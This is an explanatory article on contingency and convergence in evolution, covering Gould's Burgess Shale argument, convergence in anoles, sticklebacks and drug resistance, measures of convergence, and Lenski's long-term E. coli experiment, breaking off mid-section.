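# Contingency and convergence in evolution, and how far natural selection lets us predict long-run outcomes

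## Would evolution turn out the same way twice?

Evolution is change in the inherited make-up of populations over generations. Much of that change comes from natural selection, in which variants better suited to their surroundings leave more descendants, and some of the rest comes from chance. Biologists have long disagreed about how much today's living world owes to chance. Some stress contingency, the dependence of an outcome on earlier events that could have gone otherwise. Others stress convergence, the independent evolution of similar traits in separate lineages, and infer from it that selection would produce much the same results by many different routes. The disagreement matters for prediction because knowing which traits selection favours is enough to forecast the outcome only if the effects of chance events tend to fade.

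The usual form of the argument comes from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould's *Wonderful Life* (1989). Gould imagined rewinding the history of life to some moment in the distant past, erasing everything that came after, and letting it run again. He expected a radically different world each time. If this were done a million times, he wrote, "I doubt that anything like *Homo sapiens* would ever evolve again" (quoted in Blount, Lenski and Losos, *Contingency and determinism in evolution*, 2018).

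### The Burgess Shale dispute

Gould drew his evidence from the Burgess Shale, a rare deposit in British Columbia, about 508 million years old, that preserves soft-bodied animals. *Extraordinary fossils reveal the nature of Cambrian life* (Briggs 2015) cites a census in which only about 14% of the Burgess genera would have been preserved in an ordinary Cambrian deposit. Charles Walcott, who found the site in 1909, assigned its animals to living groups. Harry Whittington began restudying them in the 1960s and found that some did not fit any known group. When he showed a preliminary reconstruction of *Opabinia* at a conference in 1972, the audience laughed. The animal had five eyes, a long flexible proboscis and, as far as he could tell, no jointed legs.

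Gould called such animals "weird wonders". He argued that the Cambrian seas contained more disparity than the seas have contained since. Disparity is the variety of anatomical designs, and a group can have many species but little disparity, as Foote explains in *Contingency and Convergence*. Extinction later cut the Cambrian designs down to a few. Gould saw no sign that the survivors were better built, so he compared the extinction to a lottery among forms that were equally well, if differently, adapted. In another draw, *Opabinia* might have left descendants and *Pikaia*, the first known chordate, might have left none. Chordates include all the vertebrates, so that replay would have no fish, birds or people.

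Simon Conway Morris, who described several of the oddest Burgess animals as Whittington's student, had once written something close to this himself. In 1985 he suggested that a rerun of early animal diversification might have produced wiwaxiids, an extinct group of armoured sea creatures, in place of molluscs. The philosopher John Beatty quotes the passage in *Replaying Life's Tape* (2006). Conway Morris later became Gould's best-known opponent. In *The Crucible of Creation* (1998) he set out to examine the basis of Gould's conclusions, and in *Life's Solution* (2003) he made the positive case, arguing from convergence. His examples include wings, which evolved separately in insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats, and, according to a review from the National Center for Science Education, the camera eye, which both vertebrates and molluscs have. He thinks only a small number of designs are workable,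 so lineages with quite different histories keep arriving at them. *Replaying Evolution* (2017), an article in *American Scientist*, quotes his summary: "The evolutionary routes are many, but the destinations are limited." In *Evolution: like any other science it is predictable* (2010), he argued that evolution's products are far from accidental.

Gould and Conway Morris were partly arguing about different things. Gould's lottery is about which lineages survive, while Conway Morris's cases are about which adaptations evolve. If evolution were replayed, the vertebrates could die out entirely and other animals could still evolve camera eyes.

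Palaeontologists also reinterpreted the Cambrian fossils. *Morphological disparity in the Cambrian* (Briggs, Fortey and Wills, 1992) compared the range of form among Cambrian arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and crustaceans, with the range among living ones and found the two similar. It attributed the earlier impression of greater Cambrian variety to taxonomy. Specialists had based their classification on living animals and set aside as "problematic" whatever did not fit, which made the Cambrian look stranger than it was. Better family trees later included many of these animals. *Hallucigenia* turned out to be a spiny lobopod, one of a group of soft-legged, worm-like animals. *Opabinia* is now placed in the arthropod stem group, the extinct branches that split off after the arthropod line separated from its nearest living relatives but before the last common ancestor of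 all living arthropods. Briggs notes that this placement does not depend on how specialists resolve their disagreement about its limbs. Budd (2013), in *At the Origin of Animals*, writes that Gould's picture of wholly distinct body plans, later reduced in number by extinction, has "largely faded" from the palaeontological literature.

The 1992 comparison undercuts the premise about disparity, but it covered only arthropods. For another group, the scalidophoran worms, *Exotic cuticular specializations in a Cambrian scalidophoran* reports that earlier measurements also found no excess of Cambrian disparity, but adds that fine-scale features of newly found fossils could change that result. *Limited role of functional differentiation in early diversification of animals* treats high early disparity as well supported. This is compatible with the 1992 result, because animal form could have spread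 out very quickly in the Cambrian without ever exceeding its modern range, as Gould's argument required.

Reclassifying the Burgess animals does not test Gould's central claim that survival was a lottery, because an animal's place on the family tree has no bearing on whether its relatives survived by luck or by merit. It does mean that less depended on which of these species survived. *Opabinia* was a side branch of a group that survived through other members, so arthropods continued after it disappeared. The chordates did not depend on *Pikaia* alone either, since the Burgess deposits have also yielded a second chordate, *Metaspriggina*. Budd, however, argues that the wide gaps between living phyla (the major animal groups) exist because extinction removed the forms in between. If so, extinction did shape the modern pattern, but nobody has shown how much of that was due to chance.

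### What pushes replays together and apart

Fossils alone cannot settle the question, because the answer depends on how populations change. Blount and colleagues reduce evolution to four basic processes. Mutation supplies variation by altering genetic material, and recombination does so by shuffling existing variants into new combinations. Natural selection and genetic drift then determine which variants spread and which disappear.

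Genetic drift is change in the frequency of gene variants due to chance differences in survival and reproduction. Under random sampling, the frequency p of a variant in a population of N individuals with two copies of each gene changes in one generation with a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/2N). With N = 100 and p = 0.5, that is about 3.5 percentage points, and the changes accumulate over generations. Beatty illustrates this with a simulation in which populations of 100 begin at the same frequency and, without selection, reach different outcomes. Drift can spread a harmful mutation to every member of a small population. It can also eliminate a beneficial mutation from a large one, since any new mutation begins in very few individuals.

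Selection makes evolutionary outcomes repeat. In 1970 the geneticist Richard Lewontin stated three conditions for it: individuals must vary, the variants must differ in fitness (their expected success at leaving descendants in a given environment), and those differences must be heritable, so that offspring tend to resemble their parents. Where all three conditions hold, the population tends to shift towards the fitter variants. If any one fails, selection produces no lasting change. Plant and animal breeders calculate the effect of heritability with the equation R = h²S, where S is how far the selected parents differ from the population average, h² is the heritable share of the variation, and R is the change in the next generation. If the birds that breed after a drought have beaks 1 mm deeper than the average before it, and h² is 0.7, their offspring will have beaks about 0.7 mm deeper than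 that earlier average. If h² is zero, the offspring's average beak depth will be the same as before the drought.

Lewontin's conditions do not mention genes or determine which variants will exist for selection to act on. Mutation supplies those variants at random, which introduces chance into an otherwise systematic process.

How much it matters depends on the shape of the adaptive landscape, a map from genotypes to fitness that the geneticist Sewall Wright introduced in the 1930s. Selection tends to push a population uphill, toward higher fitness. The table gives two invented landscapes for a pair of genes. Each gene has an old version (a or b) and a new one (A or B).

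| Genotype | Fitness with one peak | Fitness with two peaks |
|---|---|---|
| ab (start) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ab | 1.03 | 1.05 |
| aB | 1.02 | 1.03 |
| AB | 1.06 | 0.99 |

On the one-peak landscape, every population that starts at ab ends at AB, whichever gene changes first. On the two-peak landscape, each mutation helps alone but the two together do harm. This is an example of epistasis, in which a mutation's effect depends on which other mutations are present. If mutations are rare, a population will climb to Ab or aB, depending on which mutation happens to arise and spread first. A population at aB, the lower peak, can reach Ab by single mutations only by passing through a less fit genotype.

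Real fitness landscapes have a vast number of dimensions, and their peaks shift when the environment changes. Blount and colleagues also note that the metaphor omits development, the process that turns a genotype into a body. They still use it, as most biologists do, because it shows how selection can be entirely systematic and still produce different results.

### Two senses of contingency

Gould never formally defined contingency, and Beatty found two meanings in Gould's use of the word. One is unpredictability, meaning that the same starting point in the same environment can lead to different outcomes. The two-peak landscape is an example, since nothing about the population at ab or its environment determines where it will end up.

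The other is causal dependence, in which the outcome depends on the particular state that came before. Beatty contrasts this with a marble at the bottom of a bowl, which could have rolled there from anywhere inside the lip, so its position doesn't show where it began. Gould thought that lineages do keep traces of where they began, because ancestry limits the variation on which selection can work. Whales and fish both lack legs, which is an advantage in water. But whales descend from four-legged animals and still have rudimentary pelvises, which fish, whose ancestors never had legs, do not. Beatty combines the two ideas by saying that the earlier states were needed for the outcome but did not guarantee it.

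Readers disagree about whether Gould meant a replay from an identical start or from a slightly altered one. *Wonderful Life* describes both, with one passage specifying "an identical starting point" and another altering some early event "ever so slightly". Blount and colleagues think the quotations lean towards the altered start. Beatty argues for the identical one in a blog post, *Replaying Life's Tape – No Miracles Required*, and on the Burgess argument he has the better case. Gould's key replay begins with all the Burgess animals still alive and then lets the extinction happen again. Starting from a world without *Pikaia* would skip the question he wanted to answer, which was whether its survival was luck. An altered start also leaves the alteration unexplained, whereas in a replay from an identical start the differences arise by chance.

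Splitting one population into identical copies tests whether evolution is unpredictable from the same starting point, while putting long-separated lineages into the same environment tests whether the outcome depends on their different histories. The two kinds of study can therefore give different results without either being wrong.

The philosopher Eric Desjardins connects the two senses through the idea of path dependence. As Blount and colleagues summarise his account, a path-dependent system has several possible paths from its initial state and several possible outcomes, and the path taken changes the probability of each outcome. Dependence on initial conditions is narrower, because only the initial state matters and someone who knew it exactly could in principle derive the rest. In a path-dependent system, events along the way also matter, and some may rule an outcome out or make it unavoidable.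 *Species, Historicity, and Path Dependency* (2014) applies this idea to the origin of species. On this account, a new species need not differ intrinsically from its parent at the moment of branching, because what counts is that the founding population has started on a path that ends in separation.

### Repeatable, predictable, inevitable

Whether two outcomes count as the same depends on how finely one describes them. Woodpeckers and the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar, both feed on grubs they dig out of dead wood. This way of feeding evolved at least twice, but with different anatomy. The woodpecker uses its beak and tongue, while the aye-aye gnaws with its front teeth and hooks the grub with a long thin finger. Ancestry explains the difference, since primates have no beaks and birds have no free fingers. Even traits that look alike may differ genetically. *Phenotypic complexity determines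 the predictability of molecular convergence* notes that similar traits can evolve through distinct genetic mechanisms. Similarly, Blount and colleagues find that populations in laboratory replays agree most closely in overall fitness and less in their traits and mutations. A figure for repeatability, the share of independent runs or lineages that reach the same outcome, therefore means little unless it specifies the level of description.

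Repeatability is also different from predictability. An outcome is predictable if someone can name it beforehand from what they know. A dozen populations might all evolve a trait that nobody foresaw. Some predictions are possible even when outcomes differ between populations. In theory, a variant with no effect on fitness has a chance of eventually taking over a population equal to its current frequency, so a variant at 30% will take over in about 30 of 100 identical populations. A biologist can forecast that proportion well without knowing which populations those will be.

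An outcome is inevitable if it would come about whatever happened along the way and, in the strongest version, from any starting point. A marble is bound to settle at the bottom of a bowl only if it starts inside the lip. Blount and colleagues conclude that evolution is surprisingly repeatable among close relatives and that different outcomes become likelier as lineages grow further apart. This suggests that some of the repetition an observer might credit to selection comes from a shared starting point. A list of convergences also leaves out the lineages that solved the same problem differently or never solved it, so we can't use it to work out how often a solution recurs. Conway Morris gave *Life's Solution* the subtitle *Inevitable Humans in a Lonely Universe*, but his examples of wings and eyes are evidence of repetition, and he would need much more evidence to show inevitability.

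## Why separate lineages evolve similar solutions

Lineages can evolve the same trait for different reasons, and the reason affects how well we can predict what other lineages will evolve. If only a few designs work, even very distant relatives should keep evolving them. If two lineages evolved the same trait because they inherited the same genes, we can make predictions about their close relatives but not much beyond. Other similarities come from mutations that happen to arise often, and some are coincidences. Scossa, Bulut and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism*, think most cases involve a mixture of causes. They criticize studies of plant chemistry for attributing almost all cases to selection, although the causes are very hard to tell apart.

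### Problems with few workable solutions

The palaeontologist George McGhee, whom Blount and colleagues quote, traces convergence to the "limited numbers of ways to solve a functional problem" that physics and geometry allow. Photosynthesis in dry places is an example. Plants take in carbon dioxide through pores in their leaves, and water escapes whenever the pores open. Rubisco, the enzyme that captures the gas, also captures oxygen, which wastes energy and happens more often in the heat. Maize and sugar cane have an extra set of reactions, called C4 photosynthesis, that concentrates carbon dioxide around the rubisco. Cacti have a related system, CAM, which takes in carbon dioxide at night, when less water evaporates. Scossa and colleagues cite counts of at least 61 independent origins for C4 and at least 66 for CAM. Almost all these lineages now live in arid or semi-arid regions, which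 is good evidence that selection favoured these systems there.

C4 plants all concentrate carbon dioxide, but they don't all use the same enzymes or leaf anatomy to do it. Shared ancestry also helped them evolve this ability, because the main enzymes already existed in ordinary plants, where they did other jobs.

A trait can also suit an environment without having evolved in response to it. Herbs, which have no woody stem, are common in cold regions, where they can survive the winter as seeds or underground. *Convergent evolution in angiosperms adapted to cold climates* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a reconstruction in which 58% of herbaceous species had become herbs before they met freezing temperatures, though other researchers dispute the method. If the figure is roughly right, many of these plants could move into the cold because they were already herbs, so the cold cannot explain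 why they became herbs.

### The Caribbean anoles

The best-known test of whether convergence exceeds chance comes from anoles, small tree-dwelling lizards with about 140 species in the Caribbean. *Patterns, Mechanisms and Genetics of Speciation in Reptiles and Amphibians* lists six types, called ecomorphs and named for where they live: crown-giant, trunk-crown, trunk, trunk-ground, grass-bush and twig. Trunk-ground anoles have long legs and run fast, while twig anoles are slender with short legs. Most of the six evolved separately on each of the four largest islands, Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico.

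With that many species, some should look alike by chance. Mahler, Ingram and colleagues (2013), in *Exceptional Convergence on the Macroevolutionary Landscape in Island Lizard Radiations*, therefore compared the real lizards with what chance would produce. Jonathan Losos, one of the team, explains the two tests in Anole Annals' *Replaying The Tape Of Life* (2013). In one, the team measured features such as limb length, head length and number of toe-pad scales, and calculated how much each species differed from the most similar species on another island. The average difference was much smaller than in simulations.

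The other test estimated the adaptive landscape itself. The method assumes that a trait x changes partly at random while selection pulls it towards a peak θ. Over a short time dt, the expected change is α(θ − x)dt, where α is the strength of the pull. The program looks for the smallest number of peaks that explains the measurements, given the family tree. Lizards from separate lineages on different islands count as convergent if they share a peak. The team found far more sharing than chance would produce. They concluded that the landscapes on the four islands are similar and that the peaks may have stayed in place over very long periods.

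The match is incomplete. Jamaica has no grass-bush anoles, and neither Jamaica nor Puerto Rico has trunk anoles. Some forms, such as Cuba's snail-crushing *Chamaeleolis* and a leaf-litter species on Hispaniola, have no counterpart elsewhere. Mahler and colleagues found that available area affects whether lineages reach new peaks, which may partly explain why these unusual forms live on the two largest islands. *Evolutionary opportunity and the limits of community similarity in replicate radiations* reports that anole communities on Jamaica and Hispaniola resemble each other in the lowlands but differ in the highlands.

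*The existence and evolution of morphotypes in Anolis lizards* grouped nearly all anoles by body form and found that convergence was not unusually common on either the islands or the mainland. This challenges the special status of the islands and appears to conflict with the 2013 result, though the two studies define their groups differently, which may partly explain the disagreement.

Losos thinks Gould was wrong about anoles. In the comments below Losos's article, the biologist Kevin de Queiroz objected that Gould denied only that particular species would evolve again, and might well have accepted that general types would. Mahler replied that Gould had applied contingency to mammals and predatory birds from the era when anoles diversified. Even if Mahler is right about Gould, anoles are a weak test of the idea that physics limits the possible solutions. They all belong to one group with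 similar bodies and genes, so evolution on each island started with similar animals.

### The same inherited genes

Threespine sticklebacks are small fish whose marine populations have colonised lakes and streams many times. Marine sticklebacks usually have a full row of bony plates along each side, but many freshwater populations have lost most of them. According to Conte, Arnegard and colleagues (2012), in *The probability of genetic parallelism and convergence in natural populations*, every known case of this reduction involved the same major gene, *Eda*. Other genes could in principle have caused it, since *Eda* belongs to a signalling pathway of six genes, and in mammals mutations in most of them have similar effects on hair, teeth and sweat glands. Yet researchers have linked only two of the six to plate differences in sticklebacks.

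The likely reason is that the low-plate version of *Eda* was already present in the sea. Chaturvedi, Digumarthi and Setia (2025), in *Identifying the Degree of Gene Reuse During Repeated Adaptation*, describe the "transporter" hypothesis that freshwater fish breed with marine fish and pass on freshwater variants, which then persist in the marine population. When marine fish enter a new lake, selection only has to make those variants common again.

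Natural selection can act sooner when a useful variant is already present in a population. Suppose a mutation that raises fitness by 5% arises once in a million gene copies per generation. A population of 10,000 fish has 20,000 copies of the gene, so the mutation appears about once every 50 generations. Even helpful new mutations usually soon disappear by drift, and this one has only about a 10% chance of surviving each time it appears. The average wait for one that survives is therefore about 500 generations. If 1% of the copies already carry the variant, selection can start at once on those 200 copies.

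The stickleback cases are therefore only partly independent. Selection reduced the armour in many separate lakes, but the variant behind it may have originated once. *Repeated genetic adaptation under demographic limits in kiwifruit* similarly traces nearly 90% of the genes involved in repeated adaptation in two kiwifruit species to variation inherited from their common ancestor, and only 2.4% to independent new mutations. Such cases are good evidence that selection repeatedly favours the same variant, but weak evidence that the variant would arise again.

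### Resistance to poisons and drugs

Resistance to poisons and drugs gives much better evidence that separate mutations change the same parts of a protein. Tetrodotoxin, the poison in puffer fish, paralyses animals by blocking sodium channels, the proteins that let nerves fire. Puffer fish and several snakes have evolved resistance through changes to a few amino acids where the toxin binds. DDT and pyrethroid insecticides act on the insect version of the same channel. Houseflies, cockroaches, aphids and mosquitoes have each evolved resistance through the replacement of the amino acid leucine with phenylalanine at the same position. In tuberculosis bacteria, about 95% of strains resistant to the antibiotic rifampicin have mutations in one short stretch of a single gene, *rpoB*, which codes for part of the enzyme that the drug blocks.

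Each of these poisons attacks one protein that the organism needs, and few mutations can keep the poison out and leave the protein working. A biologist who knows a drug's target can therefore often predict which gene will develop resistance before anyone has seen it happen. The prediction can fail because insects can also become resistant by breaking down insecticides faster, and bacteria by pumping drugs out of the cell. The order in which mutations build up in a resistance gene also matters, and is covered in a later section.

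### Mutations that arise easily

Some changes evolve repeatedly because they arise easily, even if others would work as well. Organophosphate insecticides kill mosquitoes by blocking an enzyme that their nerves need, and replacing the amino acid glycine with serine at position 119 of that enzyme gives strong resistance. In the malaria mosquito *Anopheles gambiae*, the DNA codon for this glycine is GGC, so a single mutation, to AGC, produces serine. In the dengue mosquito *Aedes aegypti*, the codon is GGA, which needs two mutations to code for serine. The substitution would probably help both species, but researchers have found it in several malaria mosquito species and hardly ever in *Aedes aegypti*, despite decades of spraying.

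We can check whether the supply of mutations explains a pattern by comparing the mutations that arise with those that spread. Conte and colleagues describe such a comparison for flower colour. Of 69 recorded spontaneous mutations that changed the strength of a flower's colour, 37 were in genes for the enzymes that make the pigment and 32 were in genes for transcription factors, which switch the enzyme genes on and off. But in nature, all seven evolved colour changes that researchers had located were in transcription factor genes. If evolved changes simply reflected the supply of mutations, the chance of this would be about 0.5%, so some process after mutation must have favoured changes in transcription factors. The most likely explanation is that plants need the same enzymes in other tissues, while a change in a transcription factor can affect the petals alone.

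### Chance

Separate lineages may well match by chance when a trait has few possible states. A position in DNA, for example, can hold only one of four letters. If two lineages begin with the same letter and both change it, they will end up with the same new letter about a third of the time, assuming all changes are equally likely. If their genomes have a million comparable positions and each lineage has changed 1% of them at random, both will have changed about 100 of the same positions, and about 33 of those will match by chance.

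Researchers have mistaken chance sequence matches between lineages for adaptation. *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence* describes reports of genome-wide convergence in echolocating mammals and in marine mammals. Later studies found few more matches than expected by chance. Selection may still have caused individual genes to converge, but a large number of sequence matches doesn't show that it did.

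### The aye-aye and the woodpecker

Selection can also favour the same way of life without producing the same body. The aye-aye and woodpeckers both dig grubs out of wood, but with different anatomy. Madagascar, where the aye-aye lives, has no woodpeckers, and neither do New Guinea and Australia, where the striped possum lives. This marsupial is only distantly related to the aye-aye, but it also gnaws into wood and pulls out grubs with a long finger. The two mammals evolved one solution and the birds another, which is further evidence that ancestry limits the traits selection can work with.

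Blount and colleagues describe other ways lineages can fail to converge. Grazed plants may evolve different defences, such as thorns, poisons or camouflage. A lineage may also stop on a lower peak of the adaptive landscape, short of the best design. Blount and colleagues use New Zealand to test the claim that life on an Earth-like planet would resemble life here. New Zealand had no native land mammals except bats, and it evolved wildlife unlike that found elsewhere, including kiwis, a flightless parrot and giant insects. If islands on the same planet can differ this much, the claim about other planets needs stronger evidence than a list of convergences. New Zealand doesn't show that selection is weak, however, because selection there acted on different founding lineages.

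### Relatedness and gene reuse

If inherited genes matter this much, close relatives should reuse the same genes more often than distant ones. Conte and colleagues tried to measure this. They searched for published genetic studies with "parallel" or "converg-" in the title and found 1,612, of which 25 met their criteria. To avoid counting only successes, they required that biologists had known about the repeated trait before anyone found the genes. For each pair of lineages they then calculated

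PS = Σ min(p₁, p₂),

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the change in the trait that a given gene accounts for in each lineage, and the sum runs over all the genes. Suppose gene A accounts for 70% of the change in one lineage and gene B for the other 30%, while in the second lineage A and C account for half each. The only overlap is in A, so PS is 0.5.

The average rate of gene reuse was 0.32 in studies that crossed populations and searched the whole genome, and 0.55 in studies that tested a gene the researchers already suspected. The second figure may be too high, because researchers are less likely to publish when the suspected gene turns out not to be involved. Both kinds of study gave an estimate of about 0.8 for the most recently separated lineages. For lineages whose common ancestor lived about 100 million years ago, the estimate was about 0.1 in the crosses and 0.4 in the suspected-gene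 studies. One would expect a reuse rate of 0.32 if about three equally good genes were available each time, since 1/0.32 is about 3.

The decline rests on a small sample and is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04, in a one-sided test). The survey also included only traits that had already evolved more than once, so it estimates how often the same genes are involved when a trait recurs but cannot show how often distant relatives evolve the same trait at all. Blount and colleagues warn that the evidence on traits consists of a list of cases where convergence happened and a list of cases where it didn't.

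Tobler, Greenway and Kelley (2026), in *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression of extremophile fishes*, studied ten lineages of small livebearing fish that had separately colonised springs full of hydrogen sulfide, a gas that stops cells from using oxygen. The lineages span more than 40 million years of divergence. For each of the 45 possible pairs, the team counted the genes in the gills whose activity had shifted in the same direction. The count ranged from 0 to 412 and was higher for pairs whose springs were alike in temperature, acidity, sulfide and climate (standardised effect of environmental distance −0.34, 95% interval −0.51 to −0.17). Relatedness had no clear effect, although the interval (−0.22 to 0.44) is wide enough to include a modest one.

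Hydrogen sulfide attacks machinery that nearly all animals share, so even distant relatives had the same genes to adjust. In that case the common ancestor's age matters much less. The fish also came straight from the wild, so some of the shared gene activity could be a direct reaction to the water, which the study could not separate from evolved differences. Earlier work on one of the species found a strong genetic basis for such differences, and the team conclude that adaptive evolution explains at least part of the match. Three lineages in the same spring had similar gene activity, yet a study of their genomes found hardly any matching changes in the DNA. *Parallelism in eco-morphology and gene expression despite variable evolutionary and genomic backgrounds* reports a similar gap in a northern fish, whose populations have similar body forms and gene activity but few of the same genomic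 regions involved. The age of the common ancestor may therefore matter more for which genes change than for which traits result.

### Complex traits and fewer genetic solutions

The simulations in *Phenotypic complexity determines the predictability of molecular convergence*, a 2026 preprint by Daohan Jiang, Matt Pennell and Lauren Sallan, suggest that the complexity of a trait also affects convergence. Suppose the activities of two regulatory genes, x and y, control one feature of a new organ, and selection favours x + y = 4. Then 3 and 1 will work, as will 2 and 2 and infinitely many other combinations. If selection also favours x − y = 2 for a second feature, only 3 and 1 will work. Every extra feature further limits which combinations work. The preprint represents this as CX = z, where X lists the gene activities, z lists the best values of the features, and C holds the effect of each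 gene on each feature.

Jiang and colleagues gave their simulated species 50 regulatory genes and let 20 separate lineages evolve towards the same target. When all the lineages started from the same gene activities, the differences between them first grew as the target became more complex, and then shrank. A simple target required little change, so the lineages stayed close to their shared starting point. A moderately complex target required more change but allowed many solutions, so the lineages moved further apart. A very complex target allowed so few solutions that the lineages ended up close together. When the lineages started far apart, the differences only shrank as complexity grew.

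The eyes of vertebrates, squid and insects evolved separately, yet some of the same regulatory genes control their development. Biologists usually explain this by proposing that a common ancestor had a simple light-sensing structure. In the simulations, lineages converge on similar gene activity without any such ancestral structure, as long as they have the same regulatory genes and the task is complex enough. Shared genes alone therefore cannot prove that the ancestor had such a structure, though the simulations don't show that eyes evolved without one.

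Every lineage in the model has the same target, so the simulations assume that the trait converges and test only whether the genes do. The basic version also fixes the effects of the genes, and when Jiang and colleagues let those effects evolve, the lineages stayed more different. The model has no gene duplication, which would add regulators and so give lineages more options again. How far the result applies to real organs also depends on the number of regulators. The simulations used 50, while humans have roughly 1,600 transcription factors, and nobody knows how many are free to change for any one organ. Average fitness fell as targets became more complex, so lineages with complex targets were still some way from reaching them.

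Plant chemistry suggests that complexity can also make convergence less likely. Scossa and colleagues note that caffeine, a simple molecule, has evolved repeatedly, while the complex anticancer compounds paclitaxel and vinblastine occur in only a few groups. Both findings can be right, because complexity may make a trait less likely to evolve at all but make the lineages that do evolve it more likely to use similar genes.

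### Measuring convergence

Convergence needs a measure as well as a definition. In 2015 the biologist Tristan Stayton proposed several that start from distances between species in a space of measured traits. The best known, C1, is

C1 = 1 − D_tip / D_max,

where D_tip is the distance between two living species and D_max is the greatest distance between their two lineages since they split, estimated from the family tree. If two lineages were once 10 units apart and are now 2 apart, C1 is 0.8, meaning that they have closed 80% of the gap. Researchers then compare the score with scores from simulations in which traits change at random. Another of his measures, C5, counts how many lineages have moved into the same region of the trait space.

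These measures often disagree. *A new, fast method to search for morphological convergence with shape data* lists the results of both for the six anole ecomorphs, and at the usual 5% threshold they agree only on the crown-giants. Only C1 detects convergence in trunk-ground, grass-bush and twig anoles, and only C5 detects it in trunk-crown and trunk anoles. This is partly because they measure different things. Two lineages can close most of the distance between them without many others joining them.

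A more serious problem is that C1 can indicate convergence between lineages that have only moved apart. In 2024, Grossnickle and colleagues showed that this happens often. Suppose two lineages start at (0, 0) and move steadily apart, one to (10, 3) and the other to (10, −3), so that they are now 6 units from each other. D_max can be the distance between one living species and an early ancestor of the other. The distance from (10, 3) back to the start is about 10.4, which makes C1 about 0.43. Grossnickle and colleagues proposed a version that compares the two lineages only at the same moments in time, which gives zero here because they have never been farther apart than they are now. They also found that species with unusual traits tend to score as more convergent whichever measure one uses.

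Even a perfect measure would not give the rate at which a trait evolves, because a list of convergences leaves out the lineages in which the trait could have evolved but didn't. Blount and colleagues give the example of sabre teeth, which evolved at least five times, including at least three times in the Carnivora, the order that includes cats and dogs, and once each in two other groups of mammals. If only five lineages ever hunted in the way that favours sabre teeth, the trait evolved every time, but if fifty did, it evolved in one case out of ten. Nobody knows which is closer. Elephants, octopuses and chameleons all have adaptations that evolved only once, as do humans, whose intelligence a later section discusses. A list of these would be as easy to compile as a list of convergences, and no more useful for working out a rate. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter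 starts every population and can count the ones in which the trait doesn't evolve.

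## Replay experiments that separate selection, chance and history

Gould wrote of replaying the history of life, "The bad news is that we can't possibly perform the experiment." That is still true for the whole history of life, but biologists now run small versions of the experiment with organisms that breed fast. Bacteria are especially convenient because millions fit in a flask, they divide several times a day, and they survive freezing, so experimenters can revive the ancestors years later.

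### Three kinds of replay

In a parallel replay, the experimenter starts several populations from one clone (a group of genetically identical cells) and keeps them in the same conditions. They begin alike and face the same selection, so any lasting difference between them must come from chance.

A replay from frozen ancestors, which Blount and colleagues call an analytic replay, begins once the outcome is known. The experimenter thaws samples of one population from many earlier dates and lets each evolve again, often many times. If the outcome recurs only in replays from later samples, something that happened earlier in the population's history made it more likely. Blount's team used this method to study how one population of bacteria came to feed on citrate. Woods and colleagues used it on two lineages that had competed in the same flask. The lineage that eventually won had been the less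 fit of the two early on, so a prediction based on fitness alone would have been wrong. The replays showed that this lineage was still the more likely winner, because its cells were more likely to produce mutations with large benefits.

Experiments on populations with different pasts have two phases. The populations first evolve separately and accumulate different mutations, and then researchers move them all to the same new environment. If they end up alike, selection has outweighed the effects of their different histories. Some researchers use several laboratory environments for the first phase, and others collect strains that evolved in the wild.

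### Twelve populations since 1988

The most extensively studied parallel replay is the Long-Term Evolution Experiment (LTEE), which Richard Lenski began in 1988 with twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Each population started from a single cell of the same strain, so all the variation on which selection has acted arose by mutation during the experiment. Every day, researchers transfer 1% of each population to a flask of fresh medium in which glucose limits growth. The bacteria then multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations (log₂ 100). Every 500 generations, researchers freeze a sample of each population.

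The experiment moved to Texas in 2022 and has since returned to Michigan, according to Michigan State University's *‘Evolution under a microscope’ going strong at MSU* (2025). Jeffrey Barrick, the biologist who now runs it, restarted the count at 82,000 generations on 10 September 2025, and his team froze the 82,500-generation samples that November (Barrick, *Return of the coli*, 2025). At 6.6 generations a day, the populations should have passed 84,000 generations in the summer of 2026. Two of them lag behind the others, by 2,500 and 500 generations as of August 2024, because researchers had to go back to earlier samples after contamination.

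To measure fitness, researchers mix evolved bacteria with the ancestor in equal amounts, let them compete for one growth cycle and compare how much each has multiplied. All twelve populations have become much fitter than the ancestor, and their gains have followed similar curves. *Quantifying microbial fitness in high-throughput experiments* cites an earlier analysis in which fitness was still rising after 50,000 generations, with no sign of settling at a maximum.

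All twelve populations also evolved larger cells. This surprised Lenski, who had expected smaller ones because they have more surface for their volume through which to absorb scarce food. In the LTEE's *Repeatability of Evolution*, his account on the project's website, he describes three genes in which mutations took over in all twelve populations, although the exact mutations differ in almost every case. He also reports that after 20,000 generations, two of the populations resembled each other in gene activity more than either resembled the ancestor. His group traced much of the change to a mutation in *spoT*, a gene that influences the activity of many others. When the researchers put the evolved version into the ancestor, it raised fitness and reproduced many of the same changes in activity. Eight of the twelve populations had mutations in *spoT*, but one of the two whose gene activity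 was compared did not, so a mutation in some other gene must have had a similar effect there.

The populations differ in other ways. Half evolved much higher mutation rates and so accumulated far more mutations. Small differences in fitness between populations have persisted, which suggests that they are climbing different fitness peaks. Two or more lineages coexist in many of the populations. Only one population has evolved the ability to live on citrate.

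The populations differ most when researchers change their food. After 2,000 generations of adapting to glucose, their performance varied at least ten times as much on maltose as on glucose, even though maltose is just two glucose molecules joined together. Some populations later lost the ability to grow on maltose altogether. The mutations responsible also made them resistant to phage lambda, a virus that none of the populations had met during the experiment. Selection had kept the populations similar in their growth on glucose, but it left traits that did not matter there free to diverge.

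Twelve populations are too few to estimate probabilities precisely. An outcome with a 78% chance in each population would still appear in all twelve about one time in twenty, since 0.78¹² ≈ 0.05. An outcome that appeared in just one of the twelve could have a true probability anywhere from well under 1% to almost 40%. The experiment can therefore show that larger cells are a likely result of these conditions, but it provides little information about how rare the rare outcomes are.

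### Measuring selection, chance and history

Travisano, Mongold and colleagues (1995), in *Experimental tests of the roles of adaptation, chance, and history in evolution*, used the populations' different responses to maltose to measure how much history matters. They took one clone from each of the twelve populations after 2,000 generations on glucose. The clones had a common ancestor but different mutations, and their initial fitness on maltose differed greatly. The researchers founded three new populations from each clone, and these 36 populations evolved for 1,000 generations, or about 150 days, in the same medium with maltose in place of glucose.

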